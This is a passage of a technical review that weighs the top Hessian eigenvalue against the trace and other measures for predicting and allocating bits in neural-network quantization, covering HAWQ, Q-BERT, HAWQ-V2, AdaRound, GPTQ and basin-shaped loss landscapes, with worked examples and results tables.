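| 7 | 8.4 | 18,400 | 0.00046 | 3 |
| 9 | 18.9 | 73,700 | 0.00026 | 2 |
| 11 | 0.2 | 640 | 0.00031 | 3 |

Blocks 3 and 4 are the same size, and the sharper one got more bits. But block 9, the sharpest in the network, got fewer bits than block 11, the flattest, because block 9 has 115 times as many weights. In Inception-V3, the allocation doesn't strictly follow Sᵢ. The 14th block got 2 bits and the 13th got 4, although Sᵢ was more than three times higher for the 14th.

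Dong and colleagues call the division by nᵢ a compromise to keep the network small, but it does not follow from the bound. The storage an extra bit takes and the rounding error it removes both grow in proportion to the block's size, so nᵢ cancels out if one minimizes the sum of the blocks' bounds for a given total size, with the same clipping range everywhere. Each factor of four in λᵢ then adds one bit, and block 9 would get about 3 bits more than block 11 instead of 1 fewer.

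Sᵢ also leaves out the length of the rounding error. Suppose a layer is followed by batch normalization and its weights are multiplied by 10. The network's output stays the same, but the layer's eigenvalue falls by a factor of 100. At a given number of bits, the rounding error becomes 10 times longer, so Ωᵢ and the damage from rounding stay the same, but Sᵢ falls by a factor of 100. Of HAWQ's two formulas, only Ωᵢ follows from the theory.

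### What HAWQ's experiments tested

Dong and colleagues compared HAWQ with "direct" quantization, which used no Hessian information. The table gives accuracy, with the compression of the weights in brackets:

| Network | Full precision | Direct | HAWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.37% | 90.34% (16.00×) | 92.22% (13.11×) |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 77.45% | 69.76% (15.88×) | 75.52% (12.04×) |
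| SqueezeNext, ImageNet | 69.38% | 65.39% (9.04×) | 68.02% (9.25×) |

On ResNet20, HAWQ recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but its network needed 22% more weight storage than the direct one. On Inception-V3, it needed 32% more. Some of the gain must come from those extra bits. The SqueezeNext comparison is much fairer because HAWQ's network was slightly smaller than the direct one and still 2.63 points more accurate.

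Dong and colleagues ran two ablations on Inception-V3 to test the choice of bits separately from the order of retraining. In the first, they reversed the ranking by Sᵢ, so that the blocks most sensitive by HAWQ's measure got the fewest bits, and retrained the whole network at once. Accuracy was 66.72%, against about 74.3% with the proper ranking, even though the reversed network was much larger (7.2× compression against 12.0×). The reversed network also took 50 epochs to converge instead of 30. In the second, they reversed the order of retraining. A block took 25 epochs to retrain in HAWQ's order and more than 50 in the reversed order, which also led to a lower final accuracy.

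The first ablation is strong evidence that the ranking is informative. But reversing Sᵢ reverses the effect of block size as well as curvature. A rule that gave smaller blocks more bits, ignoring curvature, would agree with HAWQ on most of ResNet20, and neither ablation compares HAWQ with such a rule.

### Q-BERT

Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT, where this problem largely disappears. Its 12 encoder layers all have the same number of weights, so size can't affect their ranking. A layer's top eigenvalue could vary greatly between parts of the training data, so their method, Q-BERT, uses the score mentioned earlier, |mean(λᵢ)| + std(λᵢ).

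Their appendix has a better controlled version of HAWQ's reversal test. They first gave 3 bits to the layers with the highest scores and 2 bits to the rest, then swapped the two groups. They tested both assignments on judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding names in news articles (CoNLL-03) and reading comprehension (SQuAD). They measured accuracy on the first two tasks and F1, which combines precision and recall, on the other two.

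| Task | Full precision | 2 bits everywhere | 2 and 3 bits, reversed | 2 and 3 bits, Q-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.00 | 84.63 | 88.42 | 92.08 |
| MNLI | 84.00 | 76.56 | 78.91 | 81.75 |
| CoNLL-03 | 95.00 | 91.06 | 92.66 | 94.37 |
| SQuAD | 88.69 | 79.60 | 79.39 | 86.95 |

Shen and colleagues describe the two mixed versions as equal in size. According to their published settings, this is exactly true for SST-2 and SQuAD, where six of the twelve layers had 3 bits. For the other two tasks, a complete swap would put eight layers at 3 bits instead of four, which could only help the reversed version, but it still did worse on all four tasks. On SQuAD, giving the six lowest-ranked layers an extra bit brought no benefit.

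But mixing precisions did not always help. Networks with a mixture of 2 and 4 bits took up the same space as networks with 3 bits everywhere and did no better, scoring 92.55% against 92.54% on SST-2 and 94.55 against 94.78 on CoNLL-03. The bound can explain this. Going from 3 bits to 2 multiplies a layer's squared error by about 5.4, while going from 3 to 4 divides it by about 4.6. For two layers of equal size, giving one 4 bits and the other 2 therefore lowers the bound only if the first layer's eigenvalue is more than 5.7 times the second's.

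SQuAD was the only task where large negative eigenvalues had shown that training stopped before reaching a minimum. Shen and colleagues expected quantization to do more damage there, and with 2 bits everywhere SQuAD did lose the most, 9.1 points compared with 3.9 to 8.4 on the other tasks. But with Q-BERT's mixture of 2 and 3 bits, MNLI lost more than SQuAD. The theory doesn't predict extra damage either, because the simple bound applies only at a minimum. Away from one, a negative eigenvalue makes the quadratic term smaller, and a nonzero gradient may raise or lower the loss.

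Yet Q-BERT's ranking beat the reverse ranking by 7.6 points on SQuAD, its largest margin on any task. In the SQuAD network's unstable seventh layer, almost 90% of the score came from the spread between samples rather than from the mean. The ranking worked best where the bound didn't hold and where the score depended least on the average top eigenvalue. Its success therefore supports the bound less than it first appears to.

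### Ranking layers and comparing networks

HAWQ and Q-BERT test whether λmax can rank the layers of one network. A separate claim is that λmax explains why rounding reduces one network's accuracy more than another's.

The evidence for the first claim is fairly good but indirect, because it comes from accuracy after retraining. *RAMP* (Población-Criado, Garcia-Gasulla and Quinones, 2026) ran a more direct test. It rounded one layer at a time to 8 bits in four image classifiers and checked how well 13 measures identified the layers where rounding reduced accuracy most. Measures that compared the network's outputs before and after rounding did best, though they had an advantage because accuracy is calculated from the same outputs. When *RAMP* used the Hessian-based measure to decide which layers to quantize, accuracy fell by more than 15 points in 4 of 8 combinations of network and processor.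 That measure was based on the trace, which *HAWQ-V2* had adopted because the top eigenvalue alone "may be sub-optimal", so the result is only indirect evidence against λmax.

These methods may go wrong partly because they treat layers as independent. In the turned trough, when each of the two weights has an error of 0.05, adding their separate contributions predicts a rise in loss of 0.25, but the true rise is 0.5 or 0.005, depending on the signs of the errors. *Augmenting Hessians with Inter-Layer Dependencies for Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2023) reports that assuming independence ranks the layers' sensitivity inaccurately in real networks, and adds estimates for pairs of layers to correct the ranking.

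Later work makes the second claim. Yang and colleagues infer from the bound that smaller eigenvalues make a network more robust to quantization, and Xia and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to end in sharp regions, which limits what any rounding method can achieve afterwards. The inference from the bound is sound if δ stays the same. But two networks can differ in their number of weights, their clipping ranges and how closely their rounding errors align with the steep directions, and any of these could outweigh a difference in λmax.

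HAWQ's own figures can't show whether high curvature explains the loss from rounding. The sharpest block of Inception-V3 had an eigenvalue 31 times that of the sharpest block of ResNet20, and direct quantization lowered accuracy by 7.69 points in Inception-V3 and 2.03 points in ResNet20. But Inception-V3 was classifying images into 1,000 classes and ResNet20 into 10, so there are other reasons to expect a bigger drop in Inception-V3. Testing the explanation requires many networks with the same architecture, task and grid, with λmax measured before rounding and the accuracy loss measured after it.

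## The argument that the rest of the spectrum matters more than its top

The λmax bound describes the most damaging rounding error of a given length. If real rounding errors point in very different directions, the other eigenvalues could matter more. *HAWQ-V2* illustrates this with the losses 100x² + y² and 100x² + 99y², which share a top eigenvalue of 200. Moving both weights by 0.1 from the minimum raises the first loss by 1.01 and the second by 1.99. The bound is 2 in both cases, which is close to the actual increase for the second loss but about twice the increase for the first.

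### The expected loss from independent errors

Suppose that the rounding errors of different weights are independent, average zero and have variance s²/12, the figure for weights that fall evenly between grid values. Written out entry by entry, the quadratic term is

½ δᵀHδ = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ

When i and j are different weights, the product δᵢδⱼ averages zero. When they are the same weight, it averages s²/12. Only the diagonal entries of the Hessian remain, and these add up to the trace:

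expected ΔL ≈ ½ × (s²/12) × tr(H)

The top eigenvalue is one term in this trace. Consider a hypothetical network with a million weights, a step size of 0.01, a λmax of 100 and a trace of 1,000. The squared length of the rounding error is about 8.3, so the λmax bound is about 417. The expected rise in loss is about 0.004, which is 100,000 times smaller.

That factor is the ratio of λmax to the average eigenvalue, here 100 to 0.001. The bound covers the case where the whole error lies along the top eigenvector, but on average only a millionth of an independent error's squared length lies in that direction. Halving λmax without changing the other eigenvalues would halve the bound but lower the expected loss by only 5%.

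The formula also shows how to account for layer size. An extra bit per weight in layer i adds storage in proportion to the layer's number of weights, nᵢ, and at a given step size it lowers the expected loss in proportion to tr(Hᵢ). The reduction in loss per unit of storage is therefore proportional to tr(Hᵢ)/nᵢ, the layer's average eigenvalue. HAWQ instead divided each block's top eigenvalue by its number of weights, which doesn't follow from the λmax bound.

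*HAWQ-V2* scores each layer by multiplying its average Hessian eigenvalue by the squared length of its rounding error. This score is twice the expected increase in loss. The method considers only bit allocations in which a layer with a higher average eigenvalue never gets fewer bits than one with a lower average. For ResNet50, this cuts the number of possible allocations from about 10³⁰ to 23,000. The method then picks the allocation with the lowest total score for the required model size, so nobody has to choose the bits by hand.

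### Lemma 1 and its assumption

The theoretical case in *HAWQ-V2* rests on its Lemma 1, which compares two layers whose rounding errors have the same length. According to the lemma, rounding the layer with the smaller average eigenvalue raises the loss less. The proof assumes that the network is at a minimum, and that the rounding error has the same component, α, along every eigenvector of the layer's Hessian. The squared length of the error is then nα², and

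δᵀHδ = α²(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) = ‖δ‖² × tr(H)/n

The assumption about equal components is very restrictive. In the turned trough, 50.5x² + 99xy + 50.5y², the eigenvectors are the two diagonals, so an error with equal components along both changes only one weight. Errors of size 0.05 in both weights break the assumption. The lemma's formula gives a rise in loss of 0.2525, but the true rise is 0.5 if the errors have the same sign and 0.005 if they have opposite signs.

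However, 0.2525 is the average of 0.5 and 0.005, so the formula is wrong for either rounding but right on average if both are equally likely. The lemma would therefore hold for expected loss if it assumed independent errors instead of equal components.

*HAWQ-V2* defines the error in the lemma as the one left after fine-tuning, when the layer has reached the grid point with the lowest loss. Minimizing the loss favours errors with small components along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so the components should be far from equal, which is a further problem for the lemma. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, where the paper was published, objected to its "very strong assumptions" and to the lack of an experiment directly justifying the lemma.

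### Hutchinson's estimator

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of the Hessian H from a few Hessian-vector products, without computing every diagonal entry. It draws a vector z whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability and computes zᵀHz. Each diagonal entry of H contributes its full value, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. Each off-diagonal entry is as likely to be added as subtracted, so its contribution averages zero. The average of zᵀHz over many draws therefore approaches the trace.

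In the turned trough, z = (1, 1) gives 400 and z = (1, −1) gives 4. Neither is close to the trace of 202, but their average equals it. *HAWQ-V2* found 50 draws per block sufficient in practice. Computing the traces of all 54 blocks of ResNet50 took 30 minutes on four GPUs.

The estimator in effect simulates rounding. Multiplying z by s/√12 gives an error vector δ with random signs and a realistic size, and ½δᵀHδ is one sample of the estimated increase in loss. The trace is proportional to the average of these samples, so its usefulness depends on how closely real rounding errors resemble the simulated ones.

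The same method works on parts of a layer. Qian, Li and Crews (2020), in *Channel-wise Hessian Aware Trace-Weighted Quantization of Neural Networks*, found the trace for a single output channel by setting the entries of z outside that channel to zero. In ResNet18, the average eigenvalue was about 0.42 for one channel in the second layer and 0.00015 for one in the eighteenth. Channels within the same layer also varied a lot, and a single average for the layer hides that variation.

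### Trace and top eigenvalue as ranking rules

*HAWQ-V2* reports results for three ImageNet classifiers next to those of HAWQ, at almost equal sizes:

| Network | HAWQ (top eigenvalue) | HAWQ-V2 (trace) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 75.52%, 7.57 MB | 75.68%, 7.57 MB |
| ResNet50 | 75.48%, 7.96 MB | 75.76%, 7.99 MB |
| SqueezeNext | 68.02%, 1.09 MB | 68.38%, 1.07 MB |

The trace does better each time, but by less than 0.4 points. *HAWQ* also relied on choosing the bits by hand, while *HAWQ-V2* automated the choice, so some or all of the gain could come from the automation. The conference's meta-review of *HAWQ-V2* called the performance improvements "modest" and gave more weight to the speed of the computation.

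A cleaner comparison comes from Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *EMQ*, a paper on predicting which allocations of bits will work well. They gave each layer of ResNet18 2, 3 or 4 bits at random, quantized 425 such networks after training, and measured their accuracy. They then checked how well various scores put the networks in order. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, where 100% would mean a perfect ordering:

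| Score based on | All networks | Most accurate half | Most accurate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 60.5% | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Trace | 74.8% | 44.1% | 30.2% |
| Model size alone | 55.1% | 32.4% | 28.7% |
| Formula found by automated search | 79.2% | 57.2% | 42.6% |

The trace beat the top eigenvalue in every column. Over all 425 networks, λmax was only about 5 points better than model size, which contains no information about curvature. Among the most accurate 20%, which are the networks that matter for someone choosing an allocation, λmax was worse than model size, and even the trace had little advantage. The formula in the last row doesn't use the Hessian, but it had an unfair advantage because the search had optimized it on the same benchmark.

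This is fairly strong evidence for the trace over λmax, but it covers one architecture, and the scores don't quite match the theory. The formula that Dong, Li and colleagues give multiplies each layer's sensitivity by its number of bits, but the expected loss depends on sensitivity times squared rounding error, which falls roughly fourfold with each added bit. Both Hessian measures might have done better if weighted by squared error.

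Ranking the layers well may also matter less than searching over them well. In *Augmenting Hessians with Inter-Layer Dependencies for Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, a progressive search was competitive with a Hessian-guided search even when it took the layers in random order.

### Steering the rounding error

Rounding algorithms can raise the loss much less than independent errors would. Suppose both weights of the turned trough are at the minimum, the step size is 0.1, and each weight lies 0.04 above a grid point. Rounding to the nearest grid point moves both weights down by 0.04 and raises the loss by 0.32. Moving one down by 0.04 and the other up by 0.06 raises the loss by 0.025. The λmax bound and the trace-based score are both higher for the second error because it is longer, even though it raises the loss less than a tenth as much.

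Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) showed how large this effect is in a real network in *Up or Down?*. They used stochastic rounding, which is more likely to send each weight to the nearer grid value, to produce the 100 random 4-bit roundings of ResNet18's first layer described earlier. These averaged 52.06% accuracy, compared with 52.29% for rounding to nearest, but 48 of them beat rounding to nearest and the best reached 63.06%. Rounding every weight up, or every weight down, gave 0.10%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

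If weights fall evenly between grid values, stochastic rounding doubles the average squared error compared with rounding to nearest. The formula for independent errors therefore predicts twice the rise in loss, but the average accuracy was almost the same under both methods. Rounding everything in one direction quadruples the squared error, about as much as removing one bit. That increase alone seems unlikely to have reduced the network to guessing, so much of the damage probably came from all the errors having the same sign.

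Nagel and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm, AdaRound, which decides for each weight whether to round up or down. Using the Hessian of the whole loss would take too much computation, so AdaRound minimizes the average squared change in each layer's output. This objective follows from the quadratic term if one ignores interactions between layers and treats the curvature of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs as constant and independent of the others.

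There are still too many combinations of rounding up and down to try them all. AdaRound gives each weight a variable between 0 (down) and 1 (up), adjusts these variables by gradient descent, and gradually pushes each one to 0 or 1. For ResNet18, this takes ten minutes on one GPU and about 1,000 unlabelled images. With all the weights at 4 bits, accuracy was 68.71%, compared with 23.99% for rounding to nearest and 69.68% at full precision. On Inception-V3, rounding to nearest gave 1.67% and AdaRound gave 75.76%, compared with 77.40% at full precision.

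*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that can round the weights of language models with up to 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits, in about four GPU hours for the largest. It handles rounding error differently, by adjusting the remaining columns of a layer's weights after rounding each one, to cancel as much as possible of the change in the layer's output. It calculates the size of each adjustment from the inverse of the Hessian of that output error.

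In the turned trough, an error of +0.05 on the first weight raises the loss by 0.126 if the second weight is unchanged. Moving the second weight by −0.049 reduces the rise to its minimum, 0.005. GPTQ would then round the second weight from its new value, adding an error that no remaining weight can offset. In a real layer, though, most columns have many later columns that can help offset their error.

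AdaRound and GPTQ reduce the accuracy lost to rounding without using extra bits or changing the original network's λmax or trace, so neither number determines how much accuracy a given network will lose on a given grid. That depends on δᵀHδ, where δ is the error the algorithm actually produces. The trace can still help to divide bits between layers, provided that the algorithm reduces the damage in each layer by a similar proportion.

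### The trace against measured sensitivity in transformers

*From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues, September 2026) tested the trace on language models rounded with GPTQ. It compared the trace with an "oracle", which rounds one layer at a time and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. The oracle takes much more work. For GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, it has to load the model about 73 times.

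Each block of GPT-2 has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) when only one of these parts is rounded. The full-precision model has a perplexity of 24.36. Uniform allocation gives every layer the same number of bits, so it has no 3.5-bit version.

| Part rounded | Average bits | Uniform | Trace | Oracle |
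|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3.0 | 38.35 | 86.36 | 45.36 |
| Attention | 3.5 | – | 28.32 | 28.61 |
| Attention | 4.0 | 26.23 | 26.23 | 26.23 |
| MLP | 3.0 | 53.71 | 120.70 | 46.15 |
| MLP | 3.5 | – | 40.12 | 28.54 |
| MLP | 4.0 | 26.23 | 27.46 | 26.23 |

For attention, the trace was about as good as the oracle at 3.5 bits and above. At 3 bits it did far worse than uniform allocation, because giving some blocks extra bits forced others down to 2 bits, where the score badly underestimates the damage. (The quadratic approximation itself may fail at that precision.)

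For the MLP, allocating bits by the trace was worse than allocating them uniformly at both 3 and 4 bits. The oracle's results at 3 and 3.5 bits show that a better allocation existed. At fractional budgets, the oracle gave the first matrix of every MLP more bits than the second and treated all blocks alike. The trace could hardly reflect this pattern, because HosseinpourFardi and colleagues had computed one trace for both matrices together. The trace instead varied mostly between early and late blocks.

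They removed this handicap in a test on Mistral-7B, a larger model, by computing a separate trace for each matrix and giving every matrix at least 3 bits. They compared the trace with a simple rule based on each matrix's role rather than on measured sensitivity. The rule adds a bit to two of the three MLP matrices, subtracts one from the third, and then adjusts the allocation to fit the bit budget. At an average of 4.5 bits, the rule gave a perplexity of 6.933 and the trace gave 7.158, compared with 6.643 at full precision. At 3.5 bits the trace did better, with 7.514 against 7.875 for the rule.

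Even at 4.5 bits per weight, the trace-based allocation did worse than uniform 4-bit rounding, which gave 6.938. The trace-based allocation had raised two kinds of attention matrix to more than 7 bits on average and left the MLP, which holds about four fifths of the weights, at around 4.

But the trace in this study comes from a local loss rather than the model's loss. The local loss measures changes in each block's output and, where attention is included, in its attention pattern. In Mistral-7B, attention matrices had 85% of the total trace but only 19% of the weights, which HosseinpourFardi and colleagues attribute to the choice of local loss. Allocating bits by the true Hessian trace might have worked better. They also ran each experiment once and did not test λmax, so the study is evidence against relying on a convenient substitute for the true trace, but it doesn't support using the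 top eigenvalue instead.

### When the top eigenvalue does count

A defender of λmax can reply that the trace and the top eigenvalue give nearly the same information when a few eigenvalues dominate. In the turned trough, λmax is 200 and the trace is 202. If every layer in a network had a spectrum like that, the two measures would rank layers of equal size almost identically, and power iteration would find the eigenvalue that makes up most of the trace.

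The top eigenvalue also matters when rounding errors align even slightly with its eigenvector. In the illustrative network with a million weights, if 1% of the error's squared length lies along the top eigenvector, that component alone raises the loss by about 4.2, a thousand times the increase expected from independent errors. Even a share of 0.01% would raise the loss by ten times the expected increase.

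*Up or Down?* has some evidence that a few directions do matter disproportionately. Rounding often shifts the average output of a layer, and one can cancel this shift by adjusting the layer's bias terms, the constants that it adds to its outputs. The correction removes the effect of the error along just one direction for each output, that of the average input. In ResNet18 at 4 bits, it raised accuracy from 23.99% to 38.87%. AdaRound, which can reduce the error's effect in all directions, reached 68.60% in the same comparison. So one direction per output accounted for a substantial part of the damage, though apparently not most of it. (These directions need not coincide with the top eigenvector of the whole network.)

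Large eigenvalues also cause most of the random variation in how much the loss rises. For independent, normally distributed errors, the average rise depends on the sum of the eigenvalues, while the variance of the rise depends on the sum of their squares. If the illustrative network has one eigenvalue of 100 and the remaining 900 of its trace is spread evenly over the others, the top eigenvalue contributes a tenth of the average rise and almost all of the variance. Even so, the standard deviation would be only 0.0006, against an average of 0.004, so independent errors alone would almost never bring the loss near the λmax bound.

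A spectrum dominated by a few large eigenvalues is also the kind that AdaRound and GPTQ can exploit best, because they have only a few steep directions to avoid and many weights to adjust. If the loss is 100x² + 100y², by contrast, every direction is equally steep, and no grid point is better than the nearest one. A high λmax is therefore most harmful under rounding to nearest, and a good algorithm can avoid much of that harm without making the network any flatter.

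## The argument that curvature at one point misses what rounding does

The λmax bound and the trace formula both use the Hessian at the original weights and assume that it describes the loss all the way to the rounded weights. Some researchers doubt this, arguing that a network can be flat by every Hessian measure and still lose most of its accuracy at 2 or 3 bits, because rounding moves the weights out of the region where the Hessian describes the loss accurately.

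### Small moves and large ones

A second derivative measures how the slope changes over a vanishingly small move. It predicts the effect of a larger move only if the curvature stays about the same along the way. Take the loss ½y² + 100y⁴, which has a minimum at y = 0 with curvature 1. Moving y from 0 to 0.01 raises the loss by 0.000051, and the quadratic term alone gives 0.00005. Moving y from 0 to 0.5 raises the loss by 6.375, but the quadratic term alone gives only 0.125.

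*BARQ* bounds this error with a constant of L₃/6, where L₃ limits how fast the curvature can change anywhere on the straight line from the original weights to the rounded ones. A measurement at the original weights can't supply L₃, because the third derivative can change along that line. In the example above, it is zero at the minimum and 1,200 at y = 0.5.

Activation functions can also make the curvature at one point misleading. ReLU, a common one, outputs zero for any negative input. If a unit's input is negative for every example in the dataset, a small change to its incoming weights has no effect on the loss, so the curvature in those directions is zero. A larger change can make the input positive for some examples, which can change the loss. *VisionMX* warns that the local approximation can fail when a change crosses a boundary like this one, or when rounding errors are large.

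### A flat basin with steep walls

Li, Ma and Cui built a model of the problem with just two weights:

f(x, y) = ½(x + u)² + (μ/2)(max{|y| − r, 0})²

The line y = 0 is called a river. Ordinary training moves the network along it towards x = −u. The other weight, y, gives the distance from the river. Up to a distance of r, the loss doesn't depend on y, and this flat strip is the basin. Beyond it are the valley walls, which have curvature μ.

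Inside the basin, the Hessian has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so λmax and the trace are both 1, whatever the value of μ. Let r = 0.1 and μ = 1,000. If rounding moves y from 0 to 0.3, the loss rises by ½ × 1,000 × 0.2² = 20. The exact quadratic term, δᵀHδ, is zero, so the Hessian predicts no rise even if the direction of the rounding error is known. The Hessian at the rounded weights has an eigenvalue of 1,000, but using that Hessian in the quadratic term would predict a rise of 45.

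This model also produces sudden failures as the number of bits falls. For the grid from −1 to 0.875 used earlier, an error of half a step in y has these effects:

| Bits | Error in y | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0037 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 22.6 |

From 3 bits to 2, the squared error grows by a factor of 5.4 and the loss by a factor of 39.

The general theory assumes three conditions instead of the formula. Within some distance of the river, the loss differs only slightly from the loss on the river. On the river, the gradient points along it. Outside the basin, the loss climbs away from the river with at least some minimum slope. The basin can be wider in some directions than in others. Li, Ma and Cui prove that a standard matrix-factorization problem, in which the product of a matrix and its transpose must match a target matrix, also meets these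 conditions locally.

### When the Hessian picks the wrong grid point

If the river runs diagonally across the grid, a method that minimizes the quadratic term can choose a very bad grid point even when a good one is nearby. Li, Ma and Cui prove this for rivers at angles of at least 30 degrees and less than 45 degrees.

In an example with an angle of 30 degrees, u = 0.3, r = 0.1 and μ = 1,000, each weight is rounded to −1, 0 or 1. The river passes through the grid point (1, 0), and the trained weights are at about (0.74, −0.15), where the loss is zero. The only curvature there is along the river. The quadratic term is therefore smallest at the grid point that requires the least movement along the river, however far it lies to the side.

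| Grid point | Predicted rise in loss | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| (1, −1) | 0.020 | 293 |
| (0, 1) | 0.002 | 801 |

Rounding to nearest gives (1, 0), which is the best choice. Minimizing the quadratic term over all nine grid points gives (0, 1), the worst of the three in the table. A method like AdaRound, which can only round each weight up or down, couldn't reach (0, 1), but with this Hessian it would choose (1, −1). The increase in true loss from these mistakes is proportional to μ, which doesn't appear in the Hessian.

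Li, Ma and Cui describe the example as deliberately stylized. In practice, AdaRound and GPTQ minimize the change in each layer's output instead of using the Hessian of the whole loss. This may partly protect them, because moving across the basin can change a layer's output, and so increase the penalty on a grid point, even while the loss stays flat.

### How quantization-aware training gets back into the basin

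QAT computes the gradient at the rounded weights and applies it to the latent ones. Suppose y has a latent value of 0.09, just inside the basin, and the allowed values are multiples of 0.16. Then y rounds to 0.16, which is outside the basin and has a loss of 1.8. Ordinary training would never correct this, because the gradient with respect to y is zero at 0.09. The gradient at 0.16 is 60, so with a learning rate of 0.001, one step of QAT moves the latent weight from 0.09 to 0.03. It now rounds to 0, and the loss falls to zero.

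Li, Ma and Cui prove that, under their conditions, QAT brings the rounded weights back into the basin in a finite number of steps. The upper bound on the number of steps is lower for a wider basin and higher for a coarser grid. They suggest this may be why larger language models tolerate aggressive quantization better, if larger models do have wider basins.

The theorem applies only to fairly wide basins. In the simplest case, the distance from the river to the edge of the basin must be more than twice the largest possible rounding error. In the 30-degree example, rounding two weights to whole numbers can move them by up to 0.71, so this distance would have to exceed 1.41. But the proof that the Hessian-based method fails there requires the same distance to be less than 1.37, so the recovery theorem doesn't cover the paper's own example of failure. QAT might still recover in that case, since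 the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### Experiments on image classifiers

If the theory is right, QAT should beat the same amount of extra ordinary training followed by rounding, and the advantage should be largest when the grid is coarse. Li, Ma and Cui tested this on ResNet-20 and its deeper relative ResNet-56, which both classify CIFAR-10 images. They trained each network for 180 epochs, then either ran 20 epochs of QAT or continued ordinary training for 20 epochs and applied AdaRound. QAT used a fixed grid that AdaRound had already fitted, so it couldn't gain by adjusting the step size. The table gives average accuracy over five runs:

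| Network | Method | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | QAT | 87.92% | 91.19% | 91.75% |
| ResNet-20 | More training, then AdaRound | 84.51% | 91.08% | 91.87% |
| ResNet-56 | QAT | 90.50% | 92.80% | 93.42% |
| ResNet-56 | More training, then AdaRound | 89.07% | 93.04% | 93.46% |

At full precision, after 180 epochs, accuracy was 91.96% for ResNet-20 and 93.50% for ResNet-56. QAT had a clear advantage in accuracy only at 2 bits. At 3 bits it was 0.11 points ahead on one network and 0.24 points behind on the other, and at 4 bits it was slightly behind on both. At 3 bits, the ResNet-56 trained with QAT had a lower loss than the competing network, 0.288 against 0.299, despite its lower accuracy.

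The gap was much larger for DeiT-Tiny, a transformer with 5 million parameters that classifies ImageNet photographs with 72.14% accuracy at full precision. QAT reached 52.78% at 2 bits, 66.60% at 3 bits and 71.01% at 4 bits. At 3 bits, GPTQ reached 56.78% and rounding to nearest reached 37.52%. Fine-tuning at full precision before GPTQ gave 56.73%. This suggests extra training alone doesn't explain QAT's lead, though the fine-tuning result comes from a single run.

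These results fit the theory, but they would also fit a loss landscape with no walls. QAT minimizes the loss of the rounded network directly, whereas AdaRound and GPTQ minimize a substitute for that loss one layer at a time. This difference should favor QAT even if the loss is exactly quadratic, and most when the rounding error is large.

Plots of the loss are more direct evidence. For the 2-bit networks, Li, Ma and Cui moved the weights along five random directions perpendicular to the line from the trained weights to the QAT solution. In all five, the loss stayed almost flat at first and then rose steeply.

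### The language-model experiment

Li, Ma and Cui also trained a Llama-style language model with 213 million parameters and quantized its weights to FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format whose allowed values are closer together near zero. They applied GPTQ to one copy and ran 3,000 steps of QAT on another, about 5% as many steps as in the original training, using the grid that GPTQ had fitted.

The loss rose steadily along the line from the trained weights to the GPTQ solution. It first fell below its starting value along the line to the QAT solution, and began to rise only beyond that solution. The QAT solution was also much closer to the trained weights, and the angle between the directions to the two solutions was about 92 degrees.

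So QAT didn't simply correct GPTQ's move by going less far in the same direction. But the 92-degree angle isn't evidence of a wall, because two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. A steady rise in loss towards the GPTQ solution isn't evidence of a wall either, because an ordinary parabola also rises steadily.

In a simulation of the matrix-factorization problem with 500 parameters, the angle was similar, at 95.3 degrees. QAT moved the parameters farther than rounding to nearest did (0.594 against 0.474), but it still cut the loss from 0.750 to 0.254. QAT's benefit therefore does not come from a shorter move, at least in this problem.

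Li, Ma and Cui acknowledge that they can't verify the shape of the whole landscape from one- and two-dimensional slices. Their theory also leaves out rounded activations and step sizes that change during training. They ran the language-model experiment once, at one precision, and present it as a proof of concept.

### Basins in other language models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of several chat models and tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Performance barely changed until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score was 88% with no noise, 86% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.002, 74% at 0.004, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

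For comparison, if a layer's weights ranged from −0.1 to 0.1, typical rounding errors would be about 0.0002 at 8 bits, 0.004 at 4 bits and 0.008 at 3 bits. If these errors behaved like random noise, 8-bit rounding would keep the weights well inside the basin, while 3-bit rounding would move them outside it.

Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B hardly had one, and the basin of the 32-billion-parameter version was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion version. Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction in each model. Moving the weights even a short distance in that direction destroyed every ability they tested. Models that could tolerate a good deal of random noise therefore still had a very steep direction, which counts against using λmax to predict the effect of rounding.

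However, these basins appear in the models' task scores, which count each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used a benchmark based on likelihood, the landscape was smooth and continuous. The flat floor could therefore come from the scoring alone. Chen and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because models inside the basin often reworded their solutions and still reached the correct answer. But their results don't show that the loss itself has a flat floor, which the model of Li, Ma and Cui assumes.

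In *Understanding the Difficulty of Low-Precision Post-Training Quantization for LLMs*, Xu, Sharify and colleagues (2024) measured the loss of a small language model, OPT-125m, along random directions from the trained weights. The loss rose like a quadratic and then levelled off at a high value. They too call the region around the trained weights a basin, but theirs is a bowl surrounded by a plateau, without a flat floor. The quadratic term overestimates the damage beyond the edge of such a bowl, whereas it underestimates the damage in the landscape of Li, Ma and Cui.

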